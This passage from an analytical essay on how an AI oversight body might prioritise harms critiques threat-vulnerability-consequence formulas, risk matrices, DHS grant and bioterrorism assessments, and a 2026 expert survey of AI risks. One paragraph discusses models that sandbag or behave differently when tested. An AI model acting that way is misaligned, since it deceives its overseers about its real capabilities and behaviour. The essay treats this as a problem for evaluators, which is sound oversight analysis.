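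A senior adviser said that the department lacked the resources to study such effects, but it took one GAO analyst a few hours to test different weights on asset and geographic risk. The test showed that a supervisor can identify which cases enter or leave the eligible group when the weights change. The department had, however, run the model more than 100 times to look for faulty data, and had found sites that it had counted in more than one city. It had also varied the weights on the types of consequence and found that this made little difference. Officials also gave Chertoff several funding options. GAO thought that leaders could make better-informed decisions if they also saw how the risk estimates and awards changed under different data, judgements and assumptions.

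Officials told GAO that their risk analysis had not used the National Asset Database, which listed a petting zoo and a popcorn factory, and GAO did not find the database on their list of sources. This conflicts with the *New York Times* report that the database was used to help divide the grants.

For fiscal 2007 the department simplified the method by using fewer variables, so that staff could follow how each assumption changed a city's rank. It also treated most of the country as equally vulnerable because terrorists can travel freely. A factor that is the same for every city has no effect on the ranking, so a year after adopting the three-part formula for these grants, the department was largely ranking cities by threat and consequence.

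### The same grants in court

Federal law now requires the government to divide these grants based on each applicant's relative threat, vulnerability and consequences from terrorism, and states have sued to enforce this requirement. In August 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the department that runs the programme, published planned allocations. In late September it issued awards that gave a group of mostly Democratic-led states over $240 million less than planned, and the only reason it gave was "Adjusted per DHS directive." New York lost 79 percent and Illinois 69 percent, according to the *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) by the State of Illinois and other plaintiffs.

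In December, Judge Mary McElroy largely agreed with the complaint. Courthouse News' *DHS unlawfully favored certain states in counterterrorism grant awards* (2025) reported her finding that the government had meant to punish states that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The new calculation gave more weight to transnational organised crime and less to population density, and it cut some awards from millions of dollars to one dollar. McElroy did not trust the department to recalculate in good faith, so she ordered it to return to the August figures.

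The disputes continued in July 2026, when 25 states sued over hundreds of millions of dollars in preparedness and security grants. They said the administration was withholding the money to change their policies on elections and immigration (CBS News, *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding*, 2026). In August, four local governments challenged new election conditions on the counterterrorism grants (Teale, *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes*, 2026). FEMA had planned to withhold 20 percent of the grants from places that refused its election reforms. On 28 September, Judge Amir Ali ruled for a coalition of cities and counties in Ohio, Texas and Tennessee, finding that Congress had not authorised the programme for that purpose (Klasfeld, *Trump can't hold terror funds 'hostage' to coerce election reforms*, 2026).

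These cases support the claim that people can audit the formula, but none of them tested whether it measures risk well. McElroy could restore the August allocation because FEMA had published it before anyone interfered. An AI supervisor that wants similar protection should record its scores, and publish those it can, before it divides its staff. The protection is limited because small changes are harder to spot than a cut of 79 percent. An official who changed a few weights by a tenth before publication might never have to explain it.

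### Cox's objections

The formula's best-known critic is the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he began with RAMCAP, a method for owners of power plants and other infrastructure that multiplies the same three factors. He then objected to the formula itself, most importantly because it does not adjust for correlations between the factors.

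Suppose that a model's safeguards are weak half the time, because someone has found a way round them and the developer has not yet fixed it. In those periods an attempt at misuse succeeds with probability 0.9, and at other times with probability 0.1. Offenders know when the safeguards are weak, and they strike then and only then. An assessor who averages over the year finds that offenders strike in half of all periods, so threat is 0.5, and that the average vulnerability is also 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives

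0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

But every attempt comes in a weak period, so the true chance of a successful attack in a given period is

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The general rule is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

*E[TV] = E[T] × E[V] + Cov(T, V)*

Here the covariance is 0.20, exactly the missing amount. The covariance can also be negative. If a developer tightened its safeguards whenever attempts increased, so that every attack met the strong version, the true chance would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the formula would overstate it fivefold.

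An error of this size can change a ranking. Suppose a second harm would do the same damage, and its threat and vulnerability are independent and both 0.6. Its chance of occurring is 0.36. The formula ranks it above the first harm, which it scores at 0.25, although the first harm's true chance is 0.45. A supervisor who followed the scores would send staff to the less likely harm.

The assessor in the example should have used 0.9 for vulnerability, which is the chance of success *given that an attack occurs*. The formula then gives the right answer. But that number is hard to find, as Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They imagine an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is at least *p*. A more patient attacker sets *p* higher, waits longer and succeeds more often. Threat and vulnerability therefore both depend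 on *p*, which the defender doesn't know and can't learn by testing the safeguards. The problem gets worse if the attacker reads the defender's ranking and responds to it.

Cox also objected that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. Suppose that an extortionist could use either of two AI models to destroy the same company's records, worth £100 million, and that each route has a 50 percent chance of success. The formula gives an expected loss of £50 million for each model, which sums to £100 million. But the extortionist can destroy the records only once. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent and the expected loss is £75 million. If both models share the same weakness, so that both routes succeed or both fail, the expected loss is £50 million. Adding up scores for separate models can therefore overstate the total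 risk in a harm domain.

A third objection is that a defender cannot work out from the scores how best to divide resources. A harm may score high because nobody can do much about it. The 2006 process also scored proposals for effectiveness to address this problem, but officials told GAO that they could not assess how well the investments worked after cities made them. New York's risk ranked in the top quarter, but its proposals ranked in the bottom quarter. That low ranking may have reflected how the city wrote its application as much as what the money would have done.

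Finally, Cox called the three numbers subjective and ambiguous. "A threat of 0.01" could refer to one group or to all of them, and to a serious attempt or a first enquiry. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to critics, Brown and Cox (2011) remarked that organisations competing for the department's money often had junior staff make up these figures.

The critics, Ezell and colleagues, had defended expected damage as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They objected that toy examples did not prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample can't show how often or how badly real rankings go wrong. Their stronger point is that nobody had shown that the formula produces better results than choosing at random. Until someone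 does, a supervisor has little reason to follow its ranking when the scores are close.

### Multiplying ratings

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 instead of estimating probabilities. They then multiply the two ratings or look up the priority in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards had encouraged the practice, although little research had rigorously checked whether it improves decisions. The practice appeals most when data are scarce, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), and data are scarce for most of the severe AI harms.

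Multiplying such ratings can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a supervisor rates two harms:

- harm A: likelihood 2, severity 5, score 10
- harm B: likelihood 4, severity 3, score 12

Suppose harm A scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, while harm B scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity. Multiplying the scores gives 10 for A and 12 for B, so B ranks higher. But if likelihood 2 means a 10 percent chance per year and likelihood 4 means 40 percent, while severity 3 means a loss of £100 million and severity 5 means £10 billion, the expected annual loss is £1 billion for A and £40 million for B. A's expected loss is 25 times B's, even though A has the lower score.

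This happens because the ratings only record an order. A severity of 5 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily five thirds as bad. The supervisor could relabel the severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 without changing their order or meaning. A would then score 20 and B would still score 12. Because the ranking depends on arbitrary labels, the supervisor can't use it to judge which harm is worse.

If each step on both scales stood for the same multiple, such as ten times as likely and ten times as bad, the supervisor could rank the harms correctly by adding the ratings instead of multiplying them. Few scales have such even steps. Even on those that do, everything above the top threshold gets a 5, so a loss of £10 billion and a loss of £1 trillion would get the same rating.

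The 2006 grants had this problem too, since the department rated vulnerability from 1 to 3 and then multiplied by the rating. A 3 counted as three times a 1, whatever the real difference was. Officials told GAO that the scale had kept them from judging how much more vulnerable one pair was than another, and for 2007 they moved to a scale that ran up to 100. The new scale helps only if the experts' scores are proportional to vulnerability, so that an attack is twice as likely to succeed at a site scored 60 as at one scored 30.

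### Where the formula still works

The formula is most reliable when nobody chooses the moment of harm. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rejected it for calculating terrorism risk but found it well suited to floods and earthquakes. Some AI harms resemble these. If a hospital uses AI to transcribe consultations, a supervisor can multiply the number of transcripts by the rate of dangerous errors and the average harm from each. These factors can still be correlated, for instance if the system makes most of its mistakes in noisy emergency departments, where errors do the most harm. But no one creates these correlations deliberately, and the supervisor can reduce the problem by calculating each department separately.

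A successful deliberate attack requires both an attempt and a vulnerable system, so its probability cannot exceed the smaller of the average threat and the average vulnerability. Multiplying the two averages can therefore understate that probability by a factor of at most 1 divided by the larger average. In the invented table, the larger average for the hospital attack is 0.8, so correlation could raise the expected loss from £10 million to at most £12.5 million. For the biological attack, the larger average is 0.02, so the expected loss could be 50 times as high, or £500 million. That would happen if the few people capable of such an attack waited for the rare moments when a model would help them.

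Two harms with identical scores can differ greatly, and the scores are least reliable for the rare and severe harms that the companies' frameworks concentrate on. The formula can still separate a harm with an expected loss in the billions from one in the thousands, provided the gap is wider than the error that correlation could cause.

Defining the factors carefully also helps. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) keeps a formula close to the familiar product but defines each term clearly. An AI supervisor could do the same by recording, for each harm, what counts as an attempt, the period covered, and whether vulnerability refers to an average week or to the week an offender would choose. For a rare harm such as a biological attack, the supervisor should show decision-makers the three estimates and the reasons for them, and leave the last column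 of the table blank.

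## Ranking unlike harms by expert judgement

Suppose a supervisor can staff one more team and must assign it to one of two harms. The supervisor's specialists expect AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks to kill about 20 people a year, and they expect faulty recruitment software to wrongly reject 100,000 job applicants. Putting the hospitals first implies that one death is worse than 5,000 wrongful rejections. No market or statute sets how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death, so two people can accept the same estimates and still rank the harms differently. Damage to elections is even harder to rank, because it has no obvious unit.

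The worst AI harms have few or no past examples, so a supervisor also has to ask experts how likely those harms are. The experts' answers tend to mix a harm's likelihood with its severity.

### Side by side or on one scale

The US Department of Homeland Security had the same difficulty with hurricanes, smuggling and terrorism. A National Research Council committee addressed it in a 2010 review of the department's risk analysis. The committee examined six models and processes and found only those for natural hazards good enough to support decisions. Nobody had tested whether the others gave valid or reliable results. Estimates for natural hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, but engineers can check them against real floods and earthquakes, so they know roughly how far to trust them.

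The department hoped to put all its risks on one scale through integrated risk analysis. The committee recommended comparative risk analysis, which compares the risks side by side, each in its own units. It concluded that a single measure for such different risks was impractical and "likely to be inaccurate or misleading". Banks can use one scale because their risks all end in lost money, so they can ask how much capital they need to survive. The committee found no equivalent for homeland security, and there is none for a supervisor that deals with both biological weapons and discrimination.

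Numerical scores can also look more precise than anyone has shown them to be. In one briefing, officials showed a National Research Council committee a protection score of 71 for a high metal fence with barbed wire and 13 for a six-foot wooden one. None of the officials could say whether the ratio meant anything, but they went on to graph such scores. The committee accepted that analysts would sometimes combine several kinds of damage in a weighted sum, and asked them to keep and report the separate estimates as well. A minister who disagrees with the weights can then change them without repeating the analysis.

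The committee was more hopeful about integrated analysis of *options*, because one measure can reduce several risks at once. Hospitals that received federal money to prepare for bioterrorism reported that they had become better at handling common medical disasters too. An AI supervisor can often compare options without deciding how much one harm matters relative to another. Suppose that five specialists could either analyse a developer's usage logs or write a new test for fraud. If analysing the logs would expose more fraud than the test and would also reveal attempted cyber attacks, it is the better choice however one weighs the two harms. If the test would expose more fraud, someone has to decide how much undetected fraud is worth accepting to learn about the cyber attacks. That question is still hard, but it is narrower than asking which harm is worse in general.

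For the remaining choices, the committee advised the department to look for options that its stakeholders could accept and to leave the decision to its leaders' judgement.

### Deliberative ranking

A group at Carnegie Mellon University had already developed a careful way to compare risks side by side. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, objected that most earlier rankings had described risks in widely varying terms, and that nobody had checked whether a second group would reach the same result. Their method works as follows:

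1. Experts define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible outcome and how well scientists understand the risk.
2. They describe each risk on a short summary sheet with the same layout.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
4. The participants discuss their reasons and agree on a group ranking.
5. Each participant ranks the risks again in private.

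The last step shows whether the discussion persuaded people or only made them go along with the group. Participants may be members of the public rather than experts. The specialists supply the facts on the sheets, and the participants decide how much each kind of damage matters.

The group tried the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Participants also received a large chart that ranked the risks separately on each attribute, so that they would not look only at deaths. In a companion paper, Kara Morgan and colleagues reported a trial with 218 risk managers. Individuals and groups generally ranked the risks similarly, even when they disagreed about how important each attribute was. This is encouraging for a supervisor, because people may be able to agree on priorities without first agreeing on an exchange rate.

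However, agreement does not show that a ranking is right. Everyone in a trial reads the same sheets, so an error on one of them pushes all the rankings in the same direction. The risks at a school are also familiar, and there are statistics for many of them. A sheet on AI-assisted biological attack would be mostly the specialists' guesses, and readers might agree closely on a number that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

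Lundberg and Willis, in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning*, brought the method closer to that kind of problem by preparing summaries of terrorist attacks and disasters and asking members of the public to rank them. The Department of Homeland Security adapted the method for cross-border threats, from terrorism and drug trafficking to diseases and invasive species. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, officials sought consensus on which threats stood out from the rest. That is a sensible aim for a supervisor too, because it can assign its next ten people once it knows which few harms deserve them, even if the order of the fifteenth and sixteenth harms is unsettled.

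### The 2026 expert survey

The largest exercise of this kind for AI is an MIT-led survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in MIT's repository, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

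For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
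| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average expert gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

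| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95 percent interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
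| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Under 10% |

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. But five risks stayed above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent.

### Dividing staff by the scores

The five leading risks have nearly the same severity scores, so a supervisor that divided forty specialists among them in proportion to severity would assign eight to each. If it used the chance of catastrophe instead, it would assign ten to dangerous capabilities, nine to weapons and cyber attacks, eight to concentration of power, seven to competition and six to false information. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably real, since it is large compared with the uncertainty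 in the two averages. The gaps among the first four risks are too small to rank them.

Averages on a five-point scale also hide important differences. An expert who is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm gives it an average severity of 3, and so does an expert who sees an even chance of negligible harm or catastrophe. But the first expects fewer than 100 deaths, while the second could be expecting more than 500,000. A supervisor would want to respond to these forecasts very differently, so the full distributions, which Saeri and colleagues also published, are more useful than the averages.

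The experts disagreed much more than the intervals in the table might suggest, because those intervals describe uncertainty about the average answer. The spread of individual answers can be estimated by working backwards. For weapons and cyber attacks, the interval extends about 6.2 points either side of the average, and 84 experts said they knew the subject. If all 84 answered, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

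(6.2 ÷ 1.96) × √84 ≈ 29 percentage points

This is larger than the average, which was 21 percent. Since a probability can't be below zero, many experts probably answered well below 21 percent while some gave far higher figures. A supervisor that plans around 21 percent may therefore be using a number that few of the experts believe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, and said that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

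In a separate question, every expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as the most concerning. Their answers also showed little agreement. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts. If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

Different people rated the severity of different risks, because experts rated only the subjects they said they knew. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. People may study a risk because it worries them, and those who accept an invitation to a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who decline. Some of the difference between two risks' ratings may therefore come from who rated them. Saeri and colleagues mention both biases.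 They chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That choice is reasonable, but it makes comparisons between risks less reliable.

#### Whether the probabilities fit together

If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Few people would accept 85 percent as a forecast. Saeri and colleagues reply that they did not ask about this joint probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Correlation could lower the figure considerably. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5 percent.

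But correlation does not change the expected number of domains with a catastrophe, which is the sum of the separate probabilities. The five leading risks contribute 0.9, the other 13 above the line at least 1.3, and the remaining six at least 0.3, for a total of at least 2.5. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 25 percent, an average of at least ten domains would have to reach the catastrophic level together whenever one did.

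This could happen because one event can fall under several headings. A pandemic that terrorists started with the help of AI might count as weapons, dangerous capabilities, governance failure and reckless competition. A supervisor that treated the 24 figures as separate risks would count the same pandemic several times. No single expert has to defend the total, since each rated only some of the risks. The averages come from overlapping groups of experts, who may have had quite different futures in mind.

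#### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe sets a threshold of either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so it contains the exchange rate between lives and money that comparative analysis is supposed to avoid. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who thinks mainly about money will therefore count much smaller harms as catastrophes than one who thinks about deaths, and readers cannot tell from the published percentage which the experts had in mind.

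Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, but argue that they needed a common scale to compare such different harms. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after pilot testers found it too low, which left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level on the scale. They also describe 10 percent as a reference point and warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. That is a good reason to give little weight to the count of 18, although they argue elsewhere that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

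The count has nevertheless been widely quoted and interpreted in different ways, which its broad definition allows. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although financial loss alone would also meet the definition. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* cited the same results as a reason to pay more attention to slow, structural harms and less to "science-fiction scenarios".

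It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. One of the experts similarly asked during the survey whether the ratings measured total harm or the difference AI makes. A supervisor needs to know the latter, because overseeing AI cannot prevent harm that would happen without AI.

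#### What a supervisor can still use

The survey is more useful for finding gaps in a list of harms than for deciding how to divide staff among them. Concentration of power and competition between developers both rank near the top, yet neither is among the four risks named in the EU's Code or the tracked categories in OpenAI's framework. Testing a model reveals little about either, so it may be best to refer them to a competition authority or a legislature. The experts' written reasons are also useful because a specialist can check a described chain of events more easily than a percentage.

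The mitigation scenario seems closer to what a supervisor needs, since it concerns how far a risk can fall. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points for dangerous capabilities and competition, and by eight for AI systems pursuing their own goals. But Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether these risks fell furthest because they are easier to reduce or because they started higher. They described the scenario briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a new regulator. They also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the results cannot show how much harm an extra team would prevent.

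### How quickly expert judgements age

The experts gave their ratings in autumn 2025, and AI has changed a lot since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

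Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected AI to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent in September 2026.

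These were forecasts of what AI can do, which is only one part of a forecast of harm. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, and they were right. A supervisor therefore has reason to suspect that the 2025 ratings are too low for harms that depend mainly on capability, such as cyber attacks, but less reason to raise the ratings for unemployment, where the effects depend on how fast businesses change.

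Todd's results also weaken a common argument for discounting the experts' high numbers. As Saeri and colleagues point out, domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and superforecasters have the better general record. But in Todd's results, the superforecasters were further off on AI capabilities. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The stricter definition explains part of the gap with the survey, but nobody can say how much of the rest comes from experts worrying too much or forecasters worrying too little.

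AI forecasting can help a supervisor update its estimates more often. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A supervisor could rerun its forecasts with AI every month and call the experts together when an estimate changes sharply. It is less clear how well AI answers the conditional questions that matter most for dividing staff, such as how the chance of a serious cyber attack would change if a regulator doubled its testing.

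### Catastrophes first or present harms first

Better estimates would not end a long-standing dispute about which AI risks to prioritize. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that some researchers want to make catastrophe from superintelligent AI a major research priority, while others would give resources to other AI risks first.

The best argument for putting catastrophes first is that they would deserve priority even if the experts were badly wrong. If only a hundredth of the panel's 21 percent for weapons and cyber attacks represents events that would kill more than a million people, the remaining 0.21 percent chance still amounts to at least 2,100 expected deaths over five years. Catastrophes are also harder to undo. A supervisor that overlooks a biased recruitment system this year can find it next year, and a court can compensate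 the applicants, but the supervisor can't wait for the first engineered pandemic to learn how to prevent one. Other bodies already deal with fraud and discrimination, while few can test whether models would help someone make biological weapons.

This argument favours any harm with a large enough imagined death toll, however weak the evidence. The National Research Council warned that long lists of speculative attacks could disrupt planning, and that experts judging attacks nobody has seen have to rely on even more subjective assumptions. A supervisor can guard against this by asking for a specific path by which an AI system could cause the deaths, and for a test that could show that the path is blocked. A harm that meets neither condition may still be real, but a testing team cannot yet do anything useful about it.

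Some would put present harms first because people are being hurt now. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was most concerned about harms that were "already materialising", including biased systems in courts and medical triage, and scams using cloned voices. Work on such harms also provides feedback. If a supervisor acts against voice-cloning scams and reported losses fall, it has some evidence that its methods work, whereas a team that guards against a catastrophe can go years without learning whether it prevented anything. Present harms can also add up to large losses. Another expert doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, which is the survey's threshold for a financial catastrophe.

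But a rule of following the best evidence would favour harms that are easy to count. New dangers would stay at the bottom of the list until they had caused enough damage to produce statistics. Todd's comparison suggests that AI can go from failing at a task to mastering it faster than most agencies revise a plan.

The case for prioritizing catastrophes is stronger when a supervisor is allocating evaluations, especially of open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. In monitoring, present harms have a stronger claim to priority because the supervisor can use complaints and usage logs to see who is being harmed and whether fewer people are being harmed over time. A supervisor that does both can reasonably set different priorities for each.

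The oversight body still has to decide how to divide its staff between groups of harms. Specialists can estimate how many deaths or wrongful rejections to expect, but whoever answers to the public should decide how to weigh one against the other. A minister may refuse to say how many wrongful rejections are as bad as a death, but can still decide openly that fifteen of forty specialists will work on harms that are already happening, and let the specialists rank the harms within each group.

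## Why fixed probabilities fail against attackers who adapt

The 272 experts who put percentages on the harms in MIT's repository used one scale for false information, environmental damage and weapons attacks. A percentage describes random machine failure quite well but describes an attack less well, because the attacker can study the defences first and may even have read the forecast. Before estimating anything, a supervisor should therefore sort the harms by what determines when each one happens.

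### Chance, choice and the cases in between

Some AI harms happen by chance, as when a transcription system mishears a dose or recruitment software marks down applicants from one district. Measuring the error rate does not change it. *Probabilistic risk assessment* suits such harms. Engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactors. They break an accident down into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a transcription system gets one dose in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and pharmacists miss one such error in 20. One dose in 200,000 then reaches a patient uncorrected, so a health service that records 20 million doses a year this way should expect about 100 cases. The supervisor can check both rates by sampling records. Nobody is trying to make the estimates wrong, but the supervisor should still repeat the check occasionally,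 because pharmacists who come to trust the software may look less carefully.

People who misuse AI often adapt to the defences against them. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital network can try several models, wait until someone publishes a new way round the safeguards, and switch models when one developer strengthens its defences. Last month's success rate describes what offenders did against last month's defences, so a supervisor has to ask how offenders would respond to each defence it might put in place.

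Some misuse is more regular when many people attempt it. Thousands of fraudsters acting separately can produce fairly steady monthly totals, much as burglars do for insurers, and a supervisor can use those totals to plan the next month's work. But the supervisor shouldn't expect the totals to stay steady after it blocks the most popular method.

Models that behave differently when tested, for instance by sandbagging, are harder to classify as either fixed risks or adaptive opponents. One view is that the model has a fixed rate of dangerous behaviour and the tests miss part of it. Another is that the model responds to being tested, which makes it more like an opponent. People disagree about whether such a model has goals in any meaningful sense, but a supervisor can make progress without settling that. It can run the same task in an obvious test and in a setting that resembles ordinary use.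 If the results differ for any reason, the rate from the tests is a poor guide to the rate in use, and the supervisor should plan as it would for an opponent. Matching results are weaker evidence, because a model that recognised both settings as tests would produce them too.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security applied risk-assessment methods like those used for nuclear reactors to attackers, who choose how to act. A 2004 presidential directive required the department to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. The contractor Battelle Memorial Institute produced the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

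The assessment covered 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, and used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter from a later review, sets out the tree's 17 stages. The first is how often a terrorist group starts an attack. The next stages are the type of target, with eight options, and the choice of agent. Later stages cover how the group obtains, produces and transports the agent, whether the authorities intervene, and whether anyone detects the release.

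Experts estimated the probability of each branch, including the branches for the terrorists' own decisions. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that scenario, then multiplied that by the deaths it would cause. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and killed tens of thousands of people. At that probability, a scenario with 20,000 deaths would add 0.000002 deaths to the expected toll. An agent's risk was the sum over all the scenarios in its tree, which could number as many as 192,928. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents.

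### The review and the department's reply

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. The council's 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the model represented terrorists.

The committee's most important objection was that experts had to say in advance what terrorists would do. In its view, the probabilities of attackers' choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". Suppose scientists discover that one agent is far deadlier than they had thought. The model's estimated death toll for that agent would rise, but the probability that terrorists choose it would stay at the experts' original estimate. Terrorists who read about the discovery would presumably become more interested in that agent.

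The National Academies also criticised the department for scaling the results so that the risks of all 28 agents added up to 1. If better detectors and quarantine cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, no number in the published ranking would change. Officials could use the ranking to divide a budget among agents, but not to tell whether the budget as a whole was reducing risk.

One of the mathematical mistakes concerned repeated attacks. If a group that has succeeded once has a 0.9 chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number of attacks is

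1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

The department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, the contractor offered a new formula, which gave 91. The analysts multiplied deaths by this number, so either formula could make the death toll wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

In a January 2008 draft, the committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department corrected the assessment's deficiencies. After the final report came out that September, five committee members wrote that the assessment should not be the foundation for later ones or for a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Parnell and colleagues added that nothing in the updated 2008 edition would have changed the committee's view of the method.

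They also offered an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the same approach beforehand would have given tiny probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as the target and airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This analogy is weaker than the committee's main objection, because any one scenario among thousands should have a small probability, and an event tree adds the scenarios up. The more serious problem is that fixed probabilities don't account for how attackers would respond if the defender locked the cockpit doors.

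The Department of Homeland Security had answered the draft in detail in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). Officials complained that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that two leading members had received the full assessment months before that report appeared. They said that only one of the supposed mathematical errors was real, that it had not affected the results, and that they had already fixed it. They also accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model. The committee had criticised a model of contagion that the department was considering for every agent in 2008, but the 2006 assessment had used that type of model only for the six contagious agents, which did not include anthrax.

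On scaling, officials replied that the White House had wanted relative risks and that they could easily remove the scaling. They had also run a simpler analysis alongside the event tree, and it matched 75 to 80 percent of the event tree's priorities. This gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both methods could still be wrong about terrorists.

The department replied to the main objection by saying that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. This answers only part of the objection, because those probabilities may be good estimates for today's defences but would have to change if the government then stockpiled a vaccine against the top-ranked agent. The department could have asked the experts again for every defence it was considering, but with thousands of probabilities in the tree, that would have been a huge task.

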